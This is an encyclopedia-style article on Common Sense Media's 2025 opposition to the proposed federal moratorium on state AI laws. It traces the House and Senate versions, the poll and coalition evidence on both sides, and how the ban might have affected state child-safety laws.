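# Common Sense Media's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

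## The proposed ban on state AI laws and the organisation that opposed it

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a clause to their main tax and spending bill to stop every state from enforcing its own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews and rates media for families, publicly opposed the clause from 12 May through its last revision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike it, and President Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. The proposal is known as the moratorium, although its Senate sponsors came to prefer "temporary pause".

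### Common Sense Media

James Steyer founded Common Sense Media and runs it as chief executive from San Francisco. Parents mostly know it for its age ratings of films, games and apps, and many schools use its teaching materials. By its own count, its ratings, research and other resources reach more than 150 million users worldwide and 1.4 million educators a year. It has also lobbied Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a long-pending bill that would impose duties on online platforms used by minors, and backed state bills on AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant. The moratorium directly threatened its work on state bills. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on House Reconciliation Bill Banning State AI Regulation for 10 Years* (2025), Steyer called the proposal "irresponsible and short-sighted" and asked the committee behind it to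 write national rules instead.

The organisation has ties to the AI industry. In January 2024 it announced a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to produce AI guidelines and educational material for families and teachers. In May 2025 IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported that US technology companies were urging Congress to override state AI laws with a light federal one. Common Sense Media still opposed the moratorium. In January 2026, half a year after the Senate vote, it joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot measure on children's safety with AI.

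### Why a budget bill

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Congress usually preempts state rules by replacing them with a federal one. The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws although Congress had passed no general AI law. *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, describes this kind of preemption as uncommon.

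Supporters probably put the moratorium in the budget package because it could then pass the Senate with Republican votes alone. Budget reconciliation is a fast-track procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority, and Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. A minority of senators can hold up an ordinary bill unless 60 vote to end debate, so a separate bill would have needed at least seven votes from outside the party. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, announced on 15 May that he would also put a ten-year moratorium into his own AI bill, so supporters had this slower route in mind as well.

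Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which bars provisions that have no real budgetary effect or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to another policy aim. Any senator can object to a provision under the rule. The presiding officer then decides on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, and waiving the objection takes 60 votes. A vice president may overrule the parliamentarian, but DLA Piper notes that none had done so in 50 years.

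A ban on enforcing state laws does not look much like a budget item, so the House attached it to one. The same section of the bill gave the US Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told his committee that the moratorium was "a necessary term and condition" of spending that money. This argument was weak. The authorised uses were all inside the Commerce Department, the states would have received nothing, and it is hard to see why the department could not buy software while California went on enforcing its laws. Lawyers at Covington expected the House language to fail, and their article *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) explains the Senate's later redrafting as an attempt to avoid that problem.

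### The House text

The ban first appeared as section 43201(c) of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), dated 11 May. For ten years from enactment, no state, county or city could "enforce any law or regulation regulating" three kinds of technology:

- an artificial intelligence model, meaning a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs;
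- an artificial intelligence system, meaning any software, hardware, application or tool that operates "in whole or in part" using AI;
- an automated decision system, meaning a computational process whose scores, classifications or recommendations materially influence or replace human decisions.

The definition of an automated decision system included processes based on plain statistical modelling or data analytics, so the proposed ban covered software that few people would call AI.

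The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing AI laws. States could still have passed them, as Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in her memo *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, but she thought they were unlikely to pass laws they could not use. Existing laws would have stayed on the books, unenforced. Press accounts that describe a ban on "passing" AI laws are wrong on this point.

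The committee print exempted some state laws from the ban. States could still enforce a law whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up permitting, procurement and similar procedures for it. They could also enforce requirements under generally applicable laws, meaning those that apply to everyone or to all technologies alike, as long as the requirements treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Fees had to be reasonable and based on cost.

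The drafters joined these exceptions with "and", so taken literally, the list required a law to meet every condition. An ordinary consumer-protection statute would have failed because its purpose was not to promote AI. Obernolte plainly did not read the list that way. He told a hearing on 21 May that states would remain free to apply fraud and deception laws that did not target AI specifically. The "and" between the two main exceptions remained until the compromise of 29 June replaced it with "or".

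Republicans changed the wording before the floor vote. The version that passed, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI "entered into interstate commerce". More importantly, it exempted any provision of state law "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and addressed the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. State laws enforced through civil lawsuits or fines got no such exemption.

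House Democrats tried twice to remove the clause. Frank Pallone of New Jersey lost a vote in the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Luz Rivas of California lost another in the Rules Committee. On 22 May the House passed the whole bill by 215–214. The vote is a poor measure of support for the moratorium, because the bill's tax and spending measures drew far more attention.

### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

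Cruz's committee released its own text on 5 June and moved the ban into the law that governs the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme. BEAD gives states about $42.5 billion in grants to build internet connections in places that lack them. A condition on federal money that states receive is much easier to justify as a budget matter.

The 5 June text went further than most descriptions of it. *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), from the advocacy group TCAI, reprints the wording in full. One subsection barred the government from committing any BEAD money to a state that did not comply with the moratorium. The next barred any "eligible entity", BEAD's term for a state or territory, from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no exception for a state that turned the money down. *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State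 Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, therefore treats the text as a free-standing ban much like the House's, which seems right given the wording. The text already included an extra $500 million for BEAD, which some accounts date to later in the month.

Cruz's draft omitted the exemption for criminal penalties, as Haykel (2025) observed the next day in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The draft was less strict than the House bill about generally applicable laws. It dropped the requirement to treat AI and comparable systems "in the same manner" and named common law, the law that judges make case by case, as an example of what states could keep.

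The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared a revised version on 21 June, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). This version replaced "moratorium" with "temporary pause", as reported in Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025). The committee published the text on 25 June. The substantive change was that the pause bound only states to which BEAD money was "obligated" (legally committed) after the bill became law. Cruz described the arrangement as voluntary. States that wanted part of the new $500 million would pause their AI laws, and the others would not have to.

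His opponents thought the wording put the whole $42.45 billion at risk. Cantwell used Utah as an example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. Utah had AI laws and a BEAD allocation of $317 million, which the federal government had committed to the state but the state had not yet committed to the companies that would lay the cable. Cantwell argued that under the revised text, Utah could not commit the money to those companies until it certified that it was complying with the pause, even if it never asked for money from the new fund.

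Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, came to a narrower conclusion in *The AI Moratorium*. They accepted that the main funding condition applied only to money committed after enactment, but they saw a risk in a separate clause that let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state out of compliance and set no limit on which funds. A state that accepted a small share of the new money and later broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its entire broadband allocation. On this reading, states that declined the new money faced less risk, but if the department withdrew their old grants for another reason, such as poor performance, it could award that money again only with the AI condition attached.

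MacDonough reopened her review, and senators said on 26 June that she wanted a rewrite, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025). The next day, Senate Democrats announced her ruling that the provision complied with the Byrd rule as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Republicans published a corrected text the same day. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the measure, judged that the new text dealt with nearly every problem the think tank had raised about the older money.

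A state that took the new money and then broke the pause could still lose its other BEAD funds. Cruz's office did not dispute this, but maintained that states which left the new money alone ran no such risk. Cantwell's office replied that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state accepted the new money. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) covers the exchange. The ban's likely effect depends a good deal on who was right. If states could safely refuse the money, one that cared about its AI laws could have done so without much difficulty, since $500 million shared equally among fifty states is $10 million each. But Lutnick had written publicly that the bill would end "the chaos of 50 different state laws", which a voluntary scheme on that scale could hardly have done.

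The pause could probably have been enforced in court as well as through the loss of grants. It was worded as a prohibition on states, and courts have let private companies use similar wording in other federal statutes to block state enforcement. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, expected AI companies to do the same. They also argued that a right for third parties to sue could not be a "necessary term or condition" of a grant to a state, and so should have failed the Byrd rule. The parliamentarian had apparently not ruled on that point.

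On 29 June Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who had opposed the moratorium, agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years and kept the link to the new $500 million. Under the text from Blackburn's office, *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, states could still enforce generally applicable laws, including those on child online safety, if the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

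| Version (2025) | Length | How it bound the states | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee print, 11 May | 10 years | Direct ban on enforcement | Laws that ease the use of AI; generally applicable laws that treat AI like comparable technology |
| House-passed bill, 22 May | 10 years | Direct ban on enforcement | As on 11 May, plus provisions that carry a criminal penalty |
| Senate Commerce text, 5 June | 10 years | Ban on all states and territories, with BEAD money withheld from those that did not comply | Laws that ease the use of AI; generally applicable laws, including common law; no criminal-penalty exemption |
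| "Temporary pause", published 25 June | 10 years | Condition on BEAD money committed after enactment; reach over older grants in dispute | Laws that ease the use of AI; generally applicable laws |
| Corrected text, 27 June | 10 years | Condition on the new $500 million; violators could also lose older grants | Laws that ease the use of AI; generally applicable laws |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, 29 June | 5 years | As on 27 June | Laws that ease the use of AI; generally applicable laws, with child online safety, child sexual abuse material and name, image, voice or likeness named as examples, all subject to the undue-burden clause |

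## Common Sense Media's case and how it campaigned

Between 12 May and 27 June 2025, Common Sense Media fought the moratorium with three statements, two coalition letters, a poll and a petition. It argued mainly that the ban was too broad and that no federal law existed to replace the state laws it would block. Its arguments about social media, the role of the states and the budget process varied more in quality.

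### The arguments

Steyer first objected to the ban's breadth, saying in Common Sense Media's statement of 12 May that it would stop states from addressing "almost anything that touches AI". His examples were deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people), AI companions, and the safety and transparency of AI products. In a letter of 21 May, which Common Sense Media (2025) excerpted the same day, a coalition added social media recommendation algorithms (the software that chooses what a user sees next) and whistleblower protections.

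Steyer also warned that the ten-year ban would keep states from acting on "risks we haven't even imagined yet". ChatGPT had been released only two and a half years earlier. The warning is probably the best form of the argument against the ban, because it depends least on how one reads the exemptions.

In May, the coalition wrote that the provision would block states from enacting "any AI-related legislation". This was an overstatement, because the House text blocked only enforcement and exempted some laws. In its 27 June letter, the coalition narrowed the phrase to "any AI-specific protections". It also changed its claim that the ban would wipe out "all" state AI laws to "virtually all". The later wording is closer to the text, though supporters of the moratorium disputed it too.

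The second argument was that the ban would remove state rules "without putting new federal protections in place", as the May letter put it. Steyer added that Congress "has passed only one AI safety law". He almost certainly meant the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed on 19 May. That law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Federal law would therefore have filled part of the gap on deepfakes. The argument is much stronger for AI companions and recommendation feeds, because Congress had passed nothing comparable on them.

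Steyer's third argument was that the country was about to repeat the mistake it had made with social media. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on House Vote to Advance Reconciliation Bill Banning State AI Regulation* (22 May 2025), he said it had let companies "use our kids as guinea pigs for years." He had good reason to doubt that Congress would act soon. Senators first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022 and passed it 91–3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it.

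Supporters expected the moratorium to help Congress act. TechNet, a network of technology executives, argued in *Get the Facts Congressional Pause on State AI Development Laws* (2025) that a pause would give lawmakers "time to craft a national framework". Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, one of the groups behind the May letter, thought it would instead give technology companies "all the leverage to stop federal legislation". Hiner's account is more convincing because a company that faces a growing number of state laws has a reason to accept federal rules in exchange for preemption. The moratorium would already have given it preemption for ten years, so it could have lost interest in a deal until that period was nearly over.

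Steyer also called the states "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, and said they had written AI laws to suit "their residents' unique needs". The point about local needs is weak for AI because a chatbot is much the same in Utah as in Ohio, and a rule in one large state can change what a company offers everywhere. TechNet objected to the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules, which it said would fall hardest on small companies. But Steyer's other point, that states had acted while Congress stalled, holds whether or not residents' needs differ.

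His last argument was procedural. On 22 May he called the ban "a policy measure, not a budget measure", which fairly described the House text. He was still making the argument on 17 June, after Cruz's committee had tied the ban to broadband money, but it became much weaker four days later when the parliamentarian cleared the revised version. Neither his statement on her ruling nor the letter of 27 June repeated it. The coalition focused instead on what the states might lose under the broadband provision.

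### From the House to the Senate

After the 12 May statement, Common Sense Media led a letter to the leaders of Congress with the Young People's Alliance, the AI policy group Encode and Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children. The letter was sent on 21 May, the day before the House vote, and was backed by 77 organisations. When the House passed the bill anyway, Steyer said "everyone knows" the Senate would make changes and asked senators from both parties to remove the moratorium.

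The campaign then tried to show that voters and state politicians were on its side. Common Sense Media published its poll on 29 May. It also helped organise a letter from state lawmakers in all fifty states, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The lead signatories were Brandon Guffey, a Republican representative in South Carolina, and Liz Larson, a Democratic senator in South Dakota.

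The petition followed on 17 June. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) lists Consumer Reports, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen among the groups that ran it. Some of these groups had concerns beyond children. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, spoke of AI systems that mislead people in finance and health care and of the need for redress when those systems make mistakes. Sixty thousand signatures, or about 1,200 per state, is a respectable total for a clause in a budget bill that few people had heard of in April. The signatures are evidence that several advocacy groups could mobilise their supporters, but not much evidence of what the wider public thought.

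On 22 June, the day after the parliamentarian's decision, Common Sense Media (2025) said it was "disappointed" and promised to keep working with "Congressional allies" to remove the provision. Five days later the coalition sent congressional leaders a new letter. According to Encode AI (2025), more than 140 organisations backed it, nearly twice as many as in May. However, Encode AI's press release quoted the May letter, repeating its claim that the ban would stop "any AI-related legislation", which the coalition had since dropped.

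The letter's signatories were an unusual alliance. The NAACP, the American Federation of Teachers and Public Citizen signed alongside three conservative groups, the Institute for Family Studies, the Center for Arizona Policy and the Minnesota Family Council. Dozens of anti-trafficking and sexual-violence groups also signed, including Shared Hope International, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and RAINN. The school superintendents' association, the advocacy arm of the American Psychological Association and several foundations named after children who died signed too. The conservative signatories probably mattered more than the total number, because Republicans held the Senate and the campaign needed some of their votes. Senator Blackburn shared the letter on 28 June, the day before she and Cruz agreed on a compromise.

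Some signatories had interests beyond child safety. The American Association for Justice represents trial lawyers, and several law firms that sue on behalf of victims also signed. The National Digital Inclusion Alliance works on internet access and had an obvious interest in the BEAD money. The total is also slightly high, because the list's roughly 140 entries include a Substack newsletter and two job descriptions with no organisation attached, "Child Safety Advocate" and "Social Psychologist and Author".

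### The argument about broadband money

By 27 June the Senate text applied the moratorium's conditions only to the new $500 million, and the letter acknowledged the change. The coalition objected that a state that took some of that money and then failed to comply could still lose its original allocation. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, would keep "broad authority to de-obligate" that allocation, which means cancelling the government's commitment to pay it. Encode AI said more bluntly that a state that accepted any of the $500 million would put its whole share of the $42.5 billion at risk.

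The coalition read the text correctly, and Cruz's office did not dispute the point. The coalition also predicted a chilling effect. Because the definitions of AI were vague, a state could not be sure which of its technology laws would count as a breach, so it might avoid legislating on related subjects to protect its broadband grant. This seems plausible, particularly for a poor rural state with a large grant.

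The argument is hard to reconcile with the letter's opening claim that the provision would wipe out virtually all state AI laws, because a state could apparently keep its laws by refusing the new money. Cantwell's office doubted that states could safely refuse it, but the letter did not include that argument.

Encode AI also objected that small states would face lawsuits they could not afford to defend, and that future AI bills would rely on broad rights for private citizens to sue. It did not explain the second prediction, but presumably reasoned that if states could not enforce AI laws, lawmakers would turn to private lawsuits instead, which AI companies would be unlikely to welcome.

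### What voters thought

Steyer said "the American people hate" the ban. His evidence was a survey that Common Sense Media commissioned from Echelon Insights, a polling firm with two Republican founders. The survey of 1,022 voters, conducted on 20–22 May, had a margin of error of 3.4 points, according to Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*.

The campaign's favourite result was that 81% of voters, including 78% of Republicans, agreed with a statement about AI and the states. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025) gives the full statement, which begins by calling advances in AI "exciting" but risky and ends "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Few people would disagree with the first half, and the second describes the policy in its opponents' language, so the 81% is nearly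 worthless as a measure of opposition to the moratorium.

Echelon also asked about the provision itself, which 59% opposed and 25% supported. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Their opposition was 28 points below the share of Republicans who agreed with the sympathetic statement, but a 19-point lead is still too large to attribute to chance in a subgroup of a few hundred people. These figures were better evidence than the 81%, but the petition release of 17 June left them out and used the 81%. They still need some caution, because the poll release does not give the question's exact wording or its place in the questionnaire, and people who have just answered questions about children and sexualised AI content may be more likely to oppose a ban on state rules.

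A second poll with a plainer question had a similar result. YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points. The institute itself opposed the moratorium and later signed the letter of 27 June, but the poll question contained no argument for either side. Echelon's 59% was therefore probably roughly right for voters that spring.

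Supporters of the moratorium had their own poll, TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), for which Morning Consult surveyed 2,065 registered voters on 3–4 June. Asked to choose between "a single national development policy" and fifty states "mandating their own", 71% chose the national policy. Morning Consult then gave respondents a series of statements, most of them about how differing state laws would harm startups or competition with China. When asked the same question again at the end, 76% chose the national policy. TechNet cited the 76% as proof that "the American people want this pause".

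The figure does not support that claim. Morning Consult did not ask about a ten-year ban, and the moratorium contained no national policy that respondents could have preferred. The question also had no "don't know" option, although most of the others did. In the same survey, 70% agreed that national standards could still leave room for states to address their own residents' concerns. This is compatible with Echelon's finding that 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Many people apparently wanted a federal standard but did not want to lose state rules before they had one.

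*Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from passing* (2025), a YouGov poll that neither side sponsored, surveyed 14,928 adults in November, months after the Senate vote. The five answers drew 14%, 20%, 17%, 19% and 30%. If these follow YouGov's usual order, from strong support to strong opposition with "not sure" last, the public was almost evenly divided, with 34% in favour and 36% against. The question did not mention a ten-year limit, and the sample included people who do not vote, so the poll is not a direct check on the spring polls. But if the answers are in that order, opposition to preemption in general was much weaker than opposition to the ten-year ban, and "hate" overstated the public's view of both.

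### The evidence of harm to children

The coalition wrote in its letter of 27 June that 15% of high school students, "representing millions of kids", had reported knowing a classmate who was a victim of AI-generated sexual imagery. The figure comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit that surveyed 1,316 students in grades 9 to 12 online in the summer of 2024.

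In its *Survey Research on Student, Teacher, and Parent Experiences* (2024), CDT asked students a looser question, whether they had "heard about" deepfakes of anyone associated with their school in the previous school year. The examples given were students, teachers, principals, sports coaches and students' parents. Fifteen per cent had heard of a sexually explicit or intimate deepfake. Of those 202 students, 79% said that it depicted a student, or about 12% of the whole sample. Students who had heard about an incident did not necessarily know the victim.

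The "millions" come from *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024), CDT's report on the survey. *In Deep Trouble* applied the 15% to the 15.32 million students in US public high schools to estimate that 2.3 million had heard of such a deepfake. Using the 12% figure instead gives just under two million. Neither figure estimates the number of victims, because a whole school can hear about one image. When Blackburn shared the letter, she departed further from the source by writing that millions of students "said they knew a classmate" who was a victim.

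An accurate version would still have helped the campaign. About one student in eight had heard of a sexual deepfake of a fellow student in one school year, and only 34% of students thought their school was good at catching those who shared such images. In the same survey, 31% of students had heard of real intimate images circulating without consent, about twice as many as had heard of fake ones.

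The coalition had no comparable survey on AI companions. Its letter linked to a Wall Street Journal investigation of sexual conversations with Meta's chatbots, a New York Times opinion article and Common Sense Media's own assessment of companion apps. Such sources can show that the products can cause harm, which is arguably enough to justify a safety rule, but they don't show how many children are harmed. The coalition also described recommendation algorithms as "driving a generational mental health crisis", a causal claim that researchers still dispute.

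## Would the ban have blocked laws that protect children?

Supporters of the moratorium denied that it would deprive children of any real protection. They wanted to stop states from writing separate rules for AI, and they expected ordinary laws on fraud, abuse and unsafe products to still apply to AI companies. Common Sense Media thought children also needed rules made specifically for AI. Whether the moratorium would have blocked a particular law depends mostly on how the state had worded it.

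### The supporters' case

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote one of the fullest defences of the moratorium, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). They counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. Their two examples, New York's proposed Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and an Illinois bill, would both have made AI developers follow the state's own reporting rules and undergo regular outside audits. They argued that a company might cope with one such law, but that the costs add up, "especially for smaller labs and startups".

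Trade groups made the same argument more forcefully. The American Innovators Network, which speaks for start-ups, called the cost of complying with differing state rules "a complete barrier to entry" in a statement that Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee reprinted in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Cruz talked more about China. He said on CNBC that a patchwork of fifty state laws would drive AI development abroad, as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. He also objected to a single state setting the rules for the whole country, according to MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025). That objection is rather different from the one about a patchwork, because if every company followed California's rules everywhere, the country would have a single standard that Congress had not chosen.

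The figure of 1,000 exaggerates the problem because most bills never become law. By June 2025, states had enacted at least 75 AI measures that year, and Tuquero found that most of them dealt with subjects such as health care, government use, crime and elections. New York's bill is also a poor example of a threat to start-ups, since Haykel describes it as a measure on leading-edge AI, which few small companies develop. Colorado's AI law is a better example because it applies to businesses that either develop or use high-risk AI, and the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported the moratorium.

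Frazier and Thierer also argued that Congress had preempted state rules before. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 barred state rules that kept any company from offering telecommunications services, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. Neither law replaced the state rules with a new federal regime. But each took away one fairly narrow power, while the moratorium would have covered almost any state rule on AI. The Center for American Progress replied that early internet legislation often followed concrete evidence of a conflict, which it thought was missing here.

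On child safety, the ban's supporters relied on the exemption for generally applicable laws. A state can prosecute fraud whether the fraudster uses a chatbot or a telephone. Frazier and Thierer wrote that many existing rules would still cover AI, including consumer protection, civil rights law, product defects law and the common law. Cruz's committee said technology-neutral laws on privacy, child online safety and child sexual abuse material would also still apply.

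Frazier and Thierer advised states to draft new laws in the same neutral way. Instead of passing a law on AI-driven discrimination in lending, they suggested, a state could strengthen its discrimination laws "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending". That change would probably not have qualified for the House bill's exemption. The moratorium covered automated decision systems as well as AI, and the exemption required a law to treat them the same as comparable systems that were neither. Frazier and Thierer were among the moratorium's best-informed defenders, so a state legislature could have misjudged the exemption too.

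### Four state laws

A court would have had to decide whether a state law regulated AI and, if so, whether it was exempt. The table applies those tests to four kinds of law that matter to children. For the two Senate versions, the results are for a state that had taken the new broadband money and so had to observe the pause.

| State law | House-passed bill | Senate text, late June | Blackburn–Cruz compromise |
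|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law on AI-generated child abuse images | Survives | Probably survives if it punishes people who share images; doubtful if it targets AI tools | Probably survives if it punishes people who share images; otherwise goes to court |
| Civil right to sue over sexual deepfakes | Probably survives if it treats all fakes alike; otherwise goes to court and probably falls | As in the House bill, but with common-law claims expressly safe | Goes to court if it names AI |
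| Rule on AI companions for minors | Falls | Falls | Goes to court and probably falls |
| Limit on addictive feeds | Goes to court | Goes to court, with better odds for the state | Goes to court |

The criminal law had the best chance of surviving. Under the House bill's exemption for criminal penalties, prosecutions could have continued even under a law written only for AI. Cantwell, one of the moratorium's leading opponents, accepted this in her summary of its effects on state laws, writing that it "will not preempt" criminal penalties for spreading AI-generated deepfakes. This is hard to reconcile with the coalition's claim, in a May letter, that the ban would wipe out "all" state AI laws, although the coalition sent the letter a day before the House passed the bill with this exemption.

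Cantwell's summary also covered the Senate text of 5 June, where the point no longer held because Cruz's draft had dropped the criminal exemption. Center for American Progress' *4 Reasons the Senate’s AI Pause Should Be Opposed* (2025) warned that the pause would halt prosecutions under child abuse image laws "that specifically mention AI". This is probably too strong. A law that punishes someone for sharing an image regulates that person and places no requirement on the software that made the image. If it covers abuse images however people make them, it is also generally applicable. But a law against building or selling a tool that generates such images does regulate an AI system. Haykel thought courts might read "otherwise regulating" broadly enough to include laws on what AI systems produce, so the moratorium might have blocked even laws against sharing the images.

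Victims who wanted to sue would have had less protection. Cantwell expected the moratorium to block state laws that let people sue over AI-generated sexual images, though she thought Washington State's might survive as a neutral law. That law lets people sue if they are harmed by the disclosure, or threatened disclosure, of a "digitized" intimate image that identifies them. A fake made by hand in photo-editing software harms the victim in much the same way as an AI-generated one, and a law that treats both alike has a good claim to the exemption for neutral laws.

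It is also unclear whether the moratorium covered private lawsuits. It provided that no state "may enforce" its AI laws, and a victim who sues is not the state. But the exemptions mention "civil liability" among the requirements that a state could not impose on AI alone, which Haykel took as a sign that the drafters meant to block it. Either way, a victim could still have brought a common-law claim such as invasion of privacy, which the Senate text expressly protected.

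State rules on AI companions were the most likely to be blocked. California's AB 1064, a bill before the legislature in 2025, would have restricted companion chatbots for children. A Minnesota proposal would have barred minors from using companion platforms for "recreational purposes", and one in New York would have required chatbot companies to provide suicide hotline information when self-harm came up. All three single out an AI product and regulate the company behind it. There is no obvious comparable product without AI that a state could have regulated in the same way, so the exemptions in the House bill and the late-June text would not have protected them.

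Under the ban, general law would still have dealt with some of the harm. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, and his mother sued the company. Lawsuits like hers can rest on ordinary rules about negligence and defective products. They may also push companies to make safer products, but usually only after a child has been hurt, whereas the state bills would have set requirements in advance. A state could still have passed a neutral law against encouraging a minor to self-harm, but not an age limit for AI companions. Common Sense Media was right that the ban would have blocked AI-specific laws like age limits, at least until the compromise made that less certain.

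New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 is harder to classify. It restricts feeds that use data about minors to choose what they see, unless a parent consents, and it applies whether or not the software counts as AI. But the moratorium's definition of an automated decision system included recommendations that materially influence people's decisions. According to an opinion article opposing the moratorium from the right, published by Fox News, this could cover TikTok's For You feed and Instagram's recommendations. The article also raised concerns about laws in at least 12 states that require age checks or parental consent on social media. Those laws seem safer, because a rule about who may open an account does not depend on how the platform ranks its posts.

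A court could have ruled either way on New York's law. The state could have argued that choosing the next video is not the kind of decision Congress had in mind, and that its law treats all personalised feeds alike. A platform would have replied that every personalised feed is an automated decision system, so a law covering all of them still singles out that technology. The reply is strong under the House bill's equal-treatment requirement, because there may be no comparable systems outside the definition. The Senate dropped that requirement, and the change would have helped New York. Frazier and Thierer noted that judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace a state's traditional powers over health and safety, though lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies when a federal law expressly overrides state law.

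### The undue-burden clause

Senator Marsha Blackburn said the compromise would "exempt state laws that protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals" (Axios, 2025). The text from her office probably did not achieve this. It listed child online safety as an example of generally applicable law, but it followed the list with the undue-burden clause and a requirement that the law address AI to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purposes.

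A state that set an age limit for AI companions would first have had to persuade a court that a law about chatbots was generally applicable, or that Congress had made it so by putting child online safety on the list. The law also could not have placed an undue or disproportionate burden on AI, and the state would have needed to connect it to a broader purpose, such as protecting children online.

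A state might have tried to avoid the burden test by arguing that it applied only to common law, the last item on the list. Bullock and Arnold thought this reading unlikely because a comma separates the test from the list, which in their view "strongly suggests" that the test applies to every item. They added that common law is general and so unlikely to burden AI disproportionately, while a statute about AI easily could. Orrick's *What Happened to the Big Beautiful Bill’s AI Regulation Enforcement Pause?* (2025) quotes a slightly different wording that puts common law after the test, so the test cannot apply to common law alone. Bullock and Arnold concluded that the laws Blackburn wanted to save would most likely not be safe. Their main example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against imitations of their voices.

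Common Sense Media and more than 130 other organisations made the same argument about child safety in a letter to Senate leaders on 30 June. They wrote that states had passed many of these laws in response to problems created by algorithms and AI, so the laws burden AI by design and would fail the test. They also predicted that technology companies would use the vague wording to challenge nearly any state law, including in lawsuits already under way.

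The argument about design is persuasive if "disproportionate" means heavier on AI than on other technology, because a law on AI companions burdens only AI. But the word could also mean out of proportion to the law's aim, and the phrase about "broader underlying purposes" gives that reading some support. A court that accepted it could have upheld a modest safety rule. The coalition also wrote that states would have to prove that the burden was acceptable, but the text did not assign the burden of proof to either side. Some laws would not have faced the test at all, because the compromise separately exempted those that placed no requirement on AI systems. That exemption probably covers a statute that only punishes people for sharing abuse images.

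The prediction of lawsuits was sound. According to Arnold and Bullock, a company that expected a state to sue could have asked a federal court to declare that the state could not enforce its law, or it could have waited for the lawsuit and raised the moratorium as a defence. The law firm Goodwin (2025) agreed that the new exception "introduced new legal uncertainty". Even a state with a good case might have hesitated to pass a child safety law that it would have to defend for years.

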